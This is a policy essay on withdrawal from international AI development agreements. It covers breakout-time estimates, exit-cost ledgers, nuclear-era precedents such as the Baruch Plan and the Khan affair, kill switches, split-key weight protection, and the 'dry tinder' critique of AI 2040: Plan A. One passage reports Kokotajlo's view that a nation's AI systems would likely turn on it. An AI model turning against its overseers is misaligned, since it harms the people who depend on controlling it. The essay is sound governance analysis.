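The project could complete a single large training run much sooner. At half their rated speed, 500,000 H100s would take about 47 days to perform 10^27 operations, the level at which Forethought's draft treaty requires approval. The long estimate depends on researchers needing many experiments before they know what to train. A reader in the second exchange recalls that the leading company in AI 2027 used 4 × 10^28 operations to create its superintelligent system. At 30 percent of rated speed, the secret project would need about eight and a half years to perform that many. This is roughly consistent with the group's estimate, but the comparison is only between two scenarios. A much more efficient algorithm would reduce both figures.

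Critics consider such a discovery likely as long as researchers can publish freely. The AI Futures Project replies that its plan already slows algorithmic progress. Members would advance mainly by adding chips, because a secret project can copy published methods but not another country's hardware. The group also says a secret project would be much more dangerous if the agreement began after AI had automated coding. In the scenario, the agreement begins a year before that.

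For withdrawal, the chance that the agreement fails openly matters more. The team gives a secret project about a 10 percent chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040, but puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens by then at about 50 percent. After a collapse, each side would still have tens of millions of chips, and the ten-year estimate would no longer apply. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher at Forethought, calls this extra computing power "dry tinder" because members could quickly redirect it to forbidden research. The plan therefore slows a secret breakout but speeds up an open one. Limiting the number of chips would leave a state that withdraws openly with less computing power, but members would have to rely more on new algorithms for progress, which secret projects could copy.

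The available figures measure different things, as a comparison of their end points shows.

| Estimate | Time runs from | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 essay (a target) | Breakout from the best permitted model | AI that improves itself or could help with a biological attack | 2 to 3 years |
| Epoch AI: largest data centers | Empty land | Operating site | Under 2 years |
| Scher and colleagues: the US pauses alone | Start of the pause | Nearest Chinese company catches up | About 6 months |
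| AI Futures Project: secret project | Start of the agreement | Superintelligence | More than 10 years |

The six-month figure describes a rival that never stopped working, so it is not a breakout time. Scher and colleagues expect that an American–Chinese agreement without wider enforcement would last longer, perhaps a couple of years, before the next closest developer caught up.

### Two states with different capacity

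Suppose two states had leading AI programs before an agreement, and both now want to finish a model clearly better than any that existed when the agreement began. The first has given up its large clusters and frontier weights, and its researchers have moved to other work, but it can buy chips from a seller outside the agreement. The second has kept its clusters, weights and researchers, but runs its clusters under a training cap.

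| Step | Disarmed state | Capped state |
|---|---|---|
| Regain hardware and power (H) | 5 to 24 months | 0 to 1 month |
| Reassemble staff, at the same time (S) | 3 to 12 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Retrain a model at the old frontier (R) | 2 to 6 months | 0 months |
| Advance to the end point (A) | 4 to 8 months | 4 to 8 months |
| Total | 11 to 38 months | 4 to 10 months |

The hardware range for the disarmed state, based on Epoch's figures, runs from the time needed to refit an empty hall to the time needed to build a new site. The other ranges are assumptions. The longest total is more than three times the shortest because the time depends heavily on whether usable buildings remain. If nobody would sell chips to the state, it would have to create its own chip industry, and breakout would take far longer than the upper limit of 38 months.

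A member of MAGIC that had given up its old frontier weights would fall between these cases, because its commercial data centers would keep running. With the capped state's hardware and the disarmed state's other delays, it would need 9 to 26 months to break out. It would then take longer to assemble staff than hardware, and contracts that keep researchers from similar work would affect breakout time more than construction would. A monopoly would delay breakout as long as in the disarmed state's case only if it also removed the chips.

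Better algorithms would help the capped state most. If they halved the time for retraining and the final advance, the disarmed state would need 8 to 31 months and the capped state 2 to 6. Most of the disarmed state's delay comes from construction and hiring, which better algorithms would shorten only if the state could use a smaller site.

### How much warning the others get

A lawful withdrawal gives the other members warning from the day of the announcement. Let N be the notice period, P the time for preparation (the slower of hardware and staff), and F the time for forbidden training, which includes both retraining and the final advance. If inspectors keep the departing state disarmed until the day it leaves, then:

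warning = N + P + F

If the state may rebuild during the notice period, preparation and notice overlap:

warning = max(N, P) + F

For a state with its capacity intact, P is nearly zero and the warning is N + F. As training gets faster, the warning shrinks toward the notice period alone. The next table applies the formulas to the two states, using the NPT's three-month notice period and the twelve-month period in MIRI's draft.

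| Departing state | Warning with 3 months' notice | Warning with 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmed until exit | 14 to 41 months | 23 to 50 months |
| Disarmed, but free to rebuild during the notice period | 11 to 38 months | 18 to 38 months |
| Capped, with capacity intact | 7 to 11 months | 16 to 20 months |

If rebuilding takes more than a year, a rule that bars members from starting to rebuild before they leave helps the other members more than nine extra months of notice would.

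The formulas assume that preparation starts with the announcement. A government that has already built halls and recruited engineers for permitted work will have a shorter P, and the others may not know it. The response window is also shorter than the warning, because governments need time to agree on sanctions and export controls, which then take time to have an effect.

A state that breaches the agreement gives no notice. The capped state then reaches the end point 4 to 10 months after its decision, and if it works in secret, the others lose the time it takes them to notice. If they needed three months to detect the training, they would have one to seven months left. JINSA considers a nuclear breakout time of less than two months difficult to detect and answer, and the lower part of the one-to-seven-month range is below that. Any breach by the capped state would also fall short of the September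 essay's minimum of one year. Twelve months' notice would meet that minimum, but only if the state waited until the notice period ended to begin training.

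## What a departing state can take, must leave and has to rebuild

A state that leaves an AI lab agreement can take over any of the joint lab's data centers on its territory. It may then not need to rebuild a program of its own, and it would skip the months that another state would spend on buildings and chips. American officials studied the danger of such seizures in 1946, when they planned international ownership of the plants that make material for nuclear bombs.

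### Spreading the plants so that seizure gains little

The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, was written by a group under David Lilienthal for a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson. It proposed a monopoly design for nuclear energy, in which an Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. States and companies could still do work that the group considered safe, such as operating small research reactors, under license.

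Lilienthal's group accepted that the Authority could never defend a plant against the country around it, and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. The group instead wanted the Authority's charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, so the seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage". The seizure would also be a clear warning, since only the Authority could lawfully run such plants and other governments would not have to prove a hostile motive.

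The group also wanted to limit what a state could gain by seizing the Authority's plants and stockpiles. The Authority would keep stockpiles small, choose safer plant designs, and dilute or alter its material to make it unsuitable for bombs. An AI lab could similarly build some of its foreign sites only to run finished models, without the fast internal networks that large training runs need.

The balance would have taken years to create, because in 1946 all the large plants were in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that they would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition. At a meeting that August, General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, estimated that the transition would take at least five years, according to the Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946). During that time, the other countries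 would have had no comparable plants to use in response to an American seizure.

Countries without a plant would have remained exposed even after the transition, because they would have needed a friendly country with a plant to respond for them. At the same meeting, Admiral Richmond Turner expected most production plants to go to the five great powers because they were also the main industrial powers.

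Forethought's proposal would place half of the project's computing power in the United States, making an imbalance between members permanent. If the other eight founding members hosted equal parts of the rest, each would have about 6 percent of the total, an eighth of the American share. If the United States seized the computing power on its soil, the others could match it only by combining theirs. Forethought chose this division partly to persuade the United States to join and partly because the country can expand its electricity supply more easily. An even distribution would protect the other members better, but the United States, the member they most need, might refuse it.

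### Baruch's penalties

President Truman gave the negotiations to the financier Bernard Baruch. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's one major change to the plan concerned enforcement. Lilienthal's group had avoided the subject because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UN's atomic energy commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch listed the seizure of a plant among the violations that should bring swift and certain punishment. He proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect an offender.

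Baruch wanted to remove the veto because there would be little time to respond. He estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps only 12 months after seizing one of the Authority's plants, and less if it had prepared in secret. International plants would therefore shorten breakout time for any host that had not previously owned one. An AI lab faces the same problem, because each additional host improves the balance between members but also gives another government something to seize.

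The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban nuclear weapons first and set up controls afterward, and he refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on the plan on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947. According to a summary in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the commission had added in its recommendations that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defense.

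No international authority ever tried either the distributed plants or Baruch's penalties. The penalties look weaker against a powerful host. Removing the veto would make punishment lawful, but some government would still have to impose it on a country that had just acquired the means to build bombs. With distributed plants, the other members would at least have their own capacity from the first day.

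### Kill switches

Modern proposals add controls inside the machines. Forethought proposes kill switches available to the leaders of all founding members, but these would have to work inside a building that the departing host controls. If a switch stops the chips when it receives a signal, the host can cut the cables before anyone sends one. A safer version would stop the chips unless they regularly received permission to continue, so cutting the connection would also shut them down. The host's engineers would still have the chips, though, and could look for a way to bypass this control.

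A switch that destroys the chips removes this possibility, but the host keeps the building, the power supply, the local staff and any copy of the weights made before the shutdown. The members also lose what they paid for the destroyed hardware, which may be tens of billions of dollars.

This expense makes the shutdown threat less believable. A member must decide quickly whether the host is seizing the site, and a mistaken shutdown would wreck a project the member partly owns. If each of the nine founding leaders could order a shutdown alone, one could also threaten it to win an unrelated dispute. Requiring several leaders to agree would reduce that risk but give the host more time to seize the site.

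Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says in a footnote that the United States might plausibly reject foreign kill switches. It offers a milder variant in which each founding member owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. Whether this works depends on where each member's chips are. Suppose the project has 100,000 chips, half of them in the United States, and the United States owns 52 percent of the total, matching its share of the votes. If all the chips at the American sites are American-owned, the other members cannot destroy any of them.

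If every site instead contains the same mix of owners, the other members own 24,000 of the 50,000 chips in the United States. They can destroy those chips, leaving the United States with 26,000 at home, and keep the 24,000 they own elsewhere. If the United States also destroyed its chips abroad, the two sides would be nearly equal. This variant therefore protects the other members only if foreign governments can destroy nearly half the hardware at American sites, which the United States might like no better than the original kill switches.

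### Weights that no member can open alone

At the August 1946 meeting, General Charles Cabell suggested distributing bomb components among several powers so that none could use them alone, but the Security Council could call them in. The others at the meeting objected that a great power could veto the request, and that slow assembly would defeat the purpose of having bombs ready.

Forethought proposes doing this with encrypted model weights and names Shamir's Secret Sharing as a possible method. Since weights are very large files, a lab would probably encrypt them with a short key and divide the key. For nine founding members, of whom any six must agree, the lab would hide the key *s* in a formula:

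f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The lab picks the five other coefficients at random and gives each member one point on the curve. Six points determine the whole curve, including *s*, but five reveal nothing about *s*. This is exact because the arithmetic uses a finite set of whole numbers. A host that left with a stored copy of the weights would have one point and need five more.

Splitting a key among several people is a well-established method. Seven people around the world hold parts of a key that protects backups of the internet's master key for domain names, and any five of them can restore it. They expect to do so only in an emergency, whereas a joint lab would have to keep its weights readable to the chips all day.

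Special hardware can hide the weights from the people who operate a data center, but less reliably when they control the building. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. A government would have far more money and could take the machines apart. Splitting the key would therefore protect stored weights much better than weights in use.

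Departures could also lock out the members that remain. If three of the nine founders left with their parts, all six remaining members would have to agree before anyone could open the weights, and if a fourth left, the other five could not open them. The lab would need to issue new parts as soon as a member gave notice, and destroy the old ones, because six old parts would still open an old copy.

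Neither of Forethought's safeguards has a precedent at this scale. No government has publicly accepted a foreign kill switch in its main data centers, and no company is known to run a frontier model secured by a key split among states.

### Know-how goes home with the staff

A member that hosts no facilities can still take home what its scientists have learned. Lilienthal's group treated knowledge separately from plants because a formula can be passed on in conversation, while a plant takes years to build. They recommended disclosing American secrets in stages, as the Authority needed them. They could not reliably estimate how much theoretical knowledge alone would help a rival. It might save "a year or so" or make no significant difference, but the rival would still need a major program lasting many years.

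The theft of designs from Urenco, a uranium enrichment consortium founded by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, is a useful test of that judgment. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) recounts that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors in May 1972 and within a week visited the enrichment plant at Almelo without official clearance. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Late that year he spent 16 days translating documents on advanced German centrifuges, which he could access unsupervised.

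The consortium's rules required a joint commission of the three countries to approve any outsider working on the project, but a security officer did not tell the commission about Khan, according to a British government file summarized in *The Khan Affair* (2021). Khan's employer also let him take documents home to translate. The British file records no grounds for suspicion before 1975, but Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence started watching him soon after he was hired.

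Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975 with copied blueprints and contacts for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. His laboratory first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, about 28 months later, and Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s. The supplier contacts mattered as well as the blueprints. Pakistan was already buying components from Urenco's European suppliers in August 1975, before Khan left, and its later purchases included 6,200 steel tubes from a factory that Khan visited.

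Khan's partners in Europe did not learn how serious his actions were until 1979, too late to stop him. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked the prime minister why the Dutch government had waited four years to report the breach, according to Hansard (1980). Centrifuge equipment based on Urenco designs later turned up in Libya, and inspectors found an enrichment program based on the same designs in Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

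Khan was a contractor's employee from a country outside the consortium. A member state of an AI lab would have placed many researchers there openly, and it could recall them on the day it left. MAGIC's proposed contracts would forbid them to do similar work, but the departing government would be asked to enforce those contracts at home. It would be unlikely to prosecute scientists it had just recalled to restart its program.

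AI researchers would also need to carry less than Khan did. A training method can be short enough to remember, and knowing which experiments failed saves time and computing power. Weights are too large to remember, but a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a pocket-sized drive. Dividing the work into compartments would limit what any one person could take, although a large group from one country could piece much of it back together after returning home. The returning staff would still need chips, just as Khan needed machined parts, so their knowledge would help most where the state had kept its hardware.

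### Orderly exits from shared organizations

Most shared organizations lose members without a theft or a seizure. One example is the United Kingdom's departure from Euratom, the European body that inspects civil nuclear material and runs a common nuclear market. Its costs are unusually well documented. Britain gave notice to leave both Euratom and the European Union in March 2017, left on 31 January 2020, and applied Euratom's rules until 31 December 2020, 45 months after giving notice.

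Britain kept its reactors and fuel but had to replace Euratom's inspections. In *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), the business department, BEIS, forecast a one-time cost of about £29.8 million, mostly for computer systems and for recruiting and training inspectors. The new system would then cost about £10.5 million a year and need 30 to 35 staff, while Britain would save about £4 million a year in contributions. These figures cover only inspections, not research or the wider effects on trade.

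Having no replacement would have been far worse. Other countries sell nuclear fuel and equipment only to buyers under inspection, and the department judged that a British nuclear industry could not work without that trade. So Britain also needed new agreements with the IAEA, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. According to Parallel Parliament (2019), Britain was still negotiating an amendment with Japan in November 2019, though cooperation did not depend on the amendment. Britain and Euratom later reached their own cooperation agreement.

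Ownership also had to be settled, because Euratom had formally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in Britain's civil program. The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) gave Britain sole responsibility for handling the nuclear material on its territory. It ended Euratom's ownership but let foreign owners keep their rights to use the material they had stored there. An AI treaty could settle the ownership of chips and weights in the same way, preferably before any member wants to leave.

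Britain also hosted JET, Europe's main shared fusion experiment, which kept running until December 2023, almost four years after Britain left Euratom. A host would have a much stronger incentive to act in bad faith with a frontier AI lab, since controlling JET offered no decisive military or commercial advantage.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets a member leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. If CERN closed, its convention would divide any surplus among the members at that time, so a country that had already left would receive nothing. The original Intelsat allowed withdrawal after three months and then settled accounts according to the value of the departing member's investment. Forethought borrows much from Intelsat, but its draft treaty has no such settlement.

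A refund can take years if the host and the investor become enemies. In the 1970s Iran lent France $1 billion for Eurodif, a shared enrichment plant on French territory, and gained the right to a tenth of its output. After the 1979 revolution the two governments fought over repayment and uranium deliveries until they settled in 1991, and France kept the plant throughout. A middle power that invests in a joint AI lab abroad would likewise leave with a financial claim but without any of the machines.

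### A ledger of exit costs

Comparing the costs of leaving a joint AI lab requires invented cases. Suppose a middle power with a yearly economic output of $2 trillion wants 0.2 gigawatts of frontier computing capacity after it leaves, and a leading power with an output of $30 trillion wants 2 gigawatts. The middle power owns 2 percent of the lab and the leading power owns 52 percent, close to the shares of a smaller founder and the United States in Forethought's plan.

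In 2025, the research firm Bernstein estimated the full cost of a gigawatt AI data center at about $35 billion, while Nvidia's chief executive put it at $50 to $60 billion. The ledger assumes $45 billion for 2026, with two thirds going to chips and servers. It also assumes that neither state hosts the lab and that both states' old buildings remain usable.

| Further assumption | Monopoly design | Coexistence design |
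|---|---|---|
| Hardware to replace | All of it | Half for the middle power, a tenth for the leading power |
| Joint lab's yearly profit | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Yearly loss from having worse AI models | 0.5% of output for both states | 0.1% for the middle power, none for the leading power |
| Yearly loss from restricted chip supply and trade | 0.25% of output for both states | None |

The two years of losses in the ledger fall within the earlier range of 11 to 38 months for a disarmed state to break out.

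| Cost of leaving, over two years | Middle power, monopoly | Leading power, monopoly | Middle power, coexistence | Leading power, coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding compute | $6 billion | $60 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Lost profits from the lab | $0.4 billion | $10.4 billion | $0.2 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Lost access to the lab's models | $20 billion | $300 billion | $4 billion | $0 |
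| Lost chip supply and trade | $10 billion | $150 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Total of the priced items | $36.4 billion | $520.4 billion | $7.2 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Sanctions or force (not priced) | Serious risk | Others may fear retaliation | Unlikely after a lawful exit | Unlikely after a lawful exit |
| Exposure while rebuilding (not priced) | Two years behind the lab, with few other means of defense | Two years behind the lab, with strong conventional and nuclear forces | Some months with less compute | Almost none |

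Leaving the monopoly costs the middle power about five times as much as leaving the coexistence lab, and the leading power about 46 times as much. The leading power's ratio is so high because it keeps nearly everything when it leaves the coexistence lab. Each state loses a little under 2 percent of one year's output by leaving the monopoly, but this similarity follows from the assumptions, which set the largest losses in proportion to output.

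The leading power's total under the monopoly depends much more on the loss from having worse models than on the price of data centers. Halving that loss, which is the least certain number in the ledger, would reduce the total from $520 billion to about $370 billion. Raising the price of data centers to $60 billion per gigawatt would increase the total only to $540 billion.

If the leading power hosted the lab, leaving could cost it less. If it seized enough of the lab's chips, it would avoid the $60 billion for hardware. If it also obtained readable weights, it could avoid most of the $300 billion loss from worse models, and its total cost would fall to about $160 billion. The other members would therefore raise the cost of a seizure more by protecting the weights than by destroying the chips.

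The ledger describes a state that leaves in order to race. A former member that did not race would avoid most of these disadvantages under Forethought's good-standing rule, but MAGIC's export controls would still apply to it.

Sanctions are the hardest item to predict. The United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after discovering its enrichment plant. Later that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Laufer concludes that Pakistan's new strategic importance ensured it would face no meaningful sanctions. A government planning to leave an AI agreement might similarly expect its former partners to need its help on something else. The threat of force is just as uncertain, even under a treaty that authorizes MIRI's "Protective Actions".

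### How exit costs affect joining

A high exit cost keeps members in, but it also makes governments more reluctant to join. Let V be the net value of membership to a state that stays, C the cost of leaving, and p the chance that it will later have to leave. Ignoring any benefits it receives before leaving, and counting life outside the agreement as zero, joining is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × V > p × C, or p < V / (V + C)

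Suppose the middle power values lasting membership in the monopoly at $20 billion. With an exit cost of $36.4 billion, it should join only if the chance of having to leave is below about 35 percent. If it values lasting membership in the coexistence lab at $10 billion, the lower exit cost of $7.2 billion raises that limit to about 58 percent. A government that saw a 40 percent chance of having to leave would therefore choose the less valuable lab, because it could leave more cheaply.

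The value of membership also depends on how hard it would be for other members to leave. A state that closes its frontier program gains more security if its rivals would find it hard to restart theirs. Each government therefore wants leaving to be hard for the others while keeping it easy for itself. The leading power is best placed to achieve this, by hosting the machines or insisting that its own companies do the work. Smaller members would then face nearly the full difficulty of leaving, with little assurance that the leading power would stay.

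Founders can make joining more attractive by making it harder to stay out. Forethought suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold equipment from the United States if it refused to join an international project. A state under such pressure may accept stricter exit terms, but if it joined only because of the pressure, it may be more likely to leave once the pressure weakens.

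The negotiations of 1946 are weak evidence that penalties alone keep states out of an agreement. Gromyko objected to losing the veto over punishment, but another Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without any outside control. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, so milder penalties would probably not have persuaded it to join.

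An agreement could reduce the conflict by making a lawful exit cheaper than a breach. Each member might place a deposit in a country that hosts none of the lab's data centers, and recover it after serving the notice period and passing a final inspection. A state that seized a site or trained in secret would forfeit its deposit. A $2 billion deposit would be five times the middle power's two-year share of the monopoly lab's profits. The leading power might consider even $50 billion a reasonable price for the lab's weights, so a deposit would influence smaller members much more.

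Leaving could also become harder gradually. In the first year, members might contribute money and some researchers but keep their own clusters. They might hand over chips only after inspections had worked for a set period. Lilienthal's group planned a similar staged transition. This approach lets a cautious government join without giving up much at first, but it also leaves the leading power with most of its capacity during the early stages, when the other members know least about whether it intends to stay.

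## Arguments for and against keeping national capacity in reserve

Capacity that members keep in reserve can deter one of them from leaving, but it can also help a member race after leaving. Cold War strategists debated a similar problem when they asked what would keep the peace if the superpowers destroyed their nuclear weapons but still knew how to make them.

### The nuclear debate

In "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that nothing "short of universal brain surgery" could erase the knowledge of how to build weapons. A major war in a disarmed world would therefore begin with a race to rearm, and a government considering war would first have to ask whether it could win that race. Deterrence would continue, based on the ability to rearm instead of on finished weapons.

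Schelling argued that the stability of a disarmed world depended on the value of a head start. If a lead of a few weeks let one state finish its weapons and stop the other from finishing, both would want to start rearming at the first sign of trouble. If the slower state could still catch up, neither would gain much by going first. Negotiators would therefore have to consider how quickly each side could rearm, as well as what it destroyed.

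Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, built a proposal on this idea in *The Abolition* (1984). The nuclear powers would abolish their weapons by treaty but keep the ability to rebuild them within weeks. A government that revealed a hidden arsenal would soon face rebuilt arsenals elsewhere, so, in Schell's words, "blueprint would deter blueprint". His proposal also allowed defenses against missiles and aircraft, which would make a small hidden arsenal less useful while other countries rebuilt theirs.

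Michael Mazarr, an American defense analyst, suggested a less complete form of disarmament in "Virtual Nuclear Arsenals" (1995). States would keep their warheads in pieces, away from the missiles, and inspectors would monitor the storage sites. Reassembly might take days or weeks. The reserve would be part of the agreement, and each government would know roughly what the others had.

Most real reserves have no such agreement behind them. Ariel Levite's "Never Say Never Again" (2002) defined nuclear hedging as keeping, or appearing to keep, a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years. Levite found that governments often hedged while giving up weapons programs, which let them stop without making a final decision. A hedge can also give a state influence over its protector. Japan's nuclear industry, for instance, gives the United States a further reason to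 keep its promise to defend Japan.

Coexistence with limits would resemble Mazarr's proposal, because inspectors would watch programs that members openly keep. Under a monopoly design, a state might hedge in Levite's sense by keeping ordinary data centers and a few hundred good engineers for permitted work. Other members might not know how useful that reserve was.

### How much a head start is worth

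The best argument for a reserve is that a cheater gains little if the others can follow. Let D be the delay before they notice the breakout and decide to respond, P₁ the time the cheater needs to prepare, and P₂ the time they need. If both sides start from equally good models and then work equally fast, the others finish later by:

G = D + P₂ − P₁

Suppose the other members start one month after the cheater. If both sides have kept their chips and staff and need a month to prepare, the others finish one month behind. If only the cheater has kept its capacity and the others need a year to rebuild their closed programs, they finish twelve months behind, or later if they must first retrain a model they gave up.

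If both sides had really closed their programs, the gap would again be only one month, and the others would have most of a year to see the preparations. A reserve therefore mainly protects against unequal disarmament. It matters less if inspectors can confirm that everyone has given up the same things.

The best argument against a reserve is that in a crisis, each government would fear starting second because it knows its rival could start within weeks. Schelling came to stress this danger in "A World Without Nuclear Weapons?" (2009). He imagined a dozen disarmed countries with plans to rebuild their bombs at once and to strike one another's nuclear facilities first, and wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis".

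Even a small suspicion that its rival will break out could lead a government to break out first. If breaking out second would be nine times as bad for the government as ending a working agreement needlessly, it should break out once it thinks the chance that its rival will is above 10 percent. The rival can make the same calculation, and visible preparations on either side raise the other's estimate.

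Both arguments depend on whether a gap of length G is decisive, which may be more likely with AI than with nuclear weapons. A state that rebuilds its bombs second can deter the first without catching up, as long as a few of its bombs would survive an attack. But a state with the second-best AI may have no comparable threat if the best AI can disable that state's defenses or improve itself faster than anyone can follow.

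AI may also be more dangerous to its owner than bombs are. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says a country's own bombs are very unlikely to explode by accident, but he thinks its AI systems would more likely than not turn on it under current conditions. A government that believed him would expect to gain less from breaking out. It would also have less reason to threaten to race in response to another country's breakout, since a second race would add to the danger.

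### How Plan A would answer a departure

The most detailed proposal for keeping national capacity is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models in data centers that both governments can audit. The two countries would set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. Each would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. Plan A is an example of retained capacity under mutual inspection, but it has no joint lab, monopoly or otherwise, so it bears on the joint-lab designs only by comparison.

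The AI Futures Project calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction" and estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like it will happen.

Under Plan A, a state that left would lose most of what it had built since the deal began. Kokotajlo wants a breakdown to return the United States and China to roughly their earlier positions, which means destroying the newer data centers. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China would build in Canada. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move toward the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own machines to keep the United States from taking them. In Mongolia, the United States would destroy its machines as Chinese forces approached. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

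One of the plan's authors argues that the sites should be close to the rival because, if they were farther away, the two countries might fight over them, or an owner might defend its machines and keep them. Near the rival, the owner has little hope of holding the site and can destroy it without bombing it. Each country would also keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal, so that neither would be left with nothing.

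Under Plan A, a government's new hardware is meant to be destroyed however the deal ends. Giving proper notice would not let the government keep that hardware, although it would under Article X of the NPT or Finke's four-month clause. Plan A resembles MIRI's duty to disarm in this respect, but the rival's army would enforce the destruction, and the state would keep its older capacity.

### The chance that the deal fails

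Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's authors put the risk of the deal failing or being badly weakened in its first decade at about 48 percent. One of them, referring to the plan's supplement on the deal's decline, rounds the figure to about 50 percent. He considers this a larger risk than a secret project overtaking the deal, which he puts at about 20 percent.

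The 48 percent figure covers more than withdrawal, since a deal could also fail because both sides gradually stop enforcing it. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, or 18 percent over the first three years and 28 percent over the first five. The 48 percent figure is an informed guess about an agreement nobody has tried. *Introducing Plan A* supports it with two precedents: the START treaties, which lasted for decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which "barely made it two years".

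The authors treat this fragility as a reason to use the time well. They think a complete halt would break down too, and the race would resume with the safety problems still unsolved, so they would keep improving AI under supervision and use it to help with safety research. Whether that is wise depends partly on how much more dangerous the resumed race would be.

### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson thinks keeping national capacity in reserve could greatly increase the danger. Under Plan A, members hold back software progress from about 2030 but keep adding chips. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares this to stopping a fire at a city's gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

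He is concerned with an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in computing power would make one about five times faster. If C is computing power as a multiple of its 2030 level, then:

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C)

Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

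A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the online forum LessWrong objected that some research takes a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more chips will not produce it sooner. The last column below shows how much this could matter, assuming that a tenth of the year's work cannot be sped up.

| Year the deal breaks down | Computing power, relative to 2030 | Speed-up | Length of a one-year explosion | Length if a tenth of the work takes fixed time |
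|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours | 37 days |

The reader's objection makes the shortest figure hard to believe, and nobody has tested whether the fivefold rule holds over such a large range. But even 37 days, a tenth of the original year, is less time than governments took to agree on a response to North Korea in 2003.

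Under Plan A, companies would publish their new algorithms, and the members would then decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Besides having extra chips, a state that broke out could immediately start using all the banned algorithms. More countries would also have enough hardware to attempt a breakout, so each government would have more rivals to watch.

The possibility of a rapid breakout weakens the case for a reserve, even when every state holds the same chips and algorithms. If the first state to break out needs two weeks and the others need a month to notice and decide how to respond, it finishes before they begin.

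#### What the authors reply

The AI Futures Project knew of this objection before publication, because Davidson had raised it about a draft. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. The project's main answer is that AI has to improve somehow during the slowdown to help with safety research, and that chips are easier to guard than algorithms. More computing power would also let companies use safer, less efficient training methods.

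One co-author concedes that if the deal broke down with the hardware intact, the outcome could easily be worse than if no slowdown had happened. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, accepts that the case for building more data centers fails if either verification or compute destruction proves unreliable. Their reply to Davidson therefore depends on the threat to destroy the machines.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

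The first difficulty is that a rival would have to detect the breakout and destroy the data centers within days, and the defector might have tampered with the monitoring equipment and prepared troops to defend the sites. In Davidson's version, the chips also need regular encrypted permission from the rival to keep running, which would help unless the defector had secretly disabled that control. Even if the control worked, the defector could copy its weights and new algorithms elsewhere before losing the hardware.

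Davidson worries more about whether a government would choose to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. The same fear would discourage China from punishing an American breakout, because if China destroyed American data centers, the United States would destroy Chinese ones.

The shares of computing power make the problem worse for China. According to figures Davidson takes from the plan, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 percent. The cold-storage stocks would instead be divided in line with the shares before the deal, when the United States had 80 percent and China 8 percent. If mutual destruction left only those stocks, China would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. China could therefore punish the United States for leaving only by giving up most of its relative gains.

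The threat might do little to deter an American president who cared mainly about the country's lead over China. The United States would lose an enormous amount of hardware by leaving, but it would regain its old tenfold lead in what remained. China would keep its gains only if the deal ended without destruction, and Davidson expects that such a breakdown would leave China much better placed to win a race than it is today.

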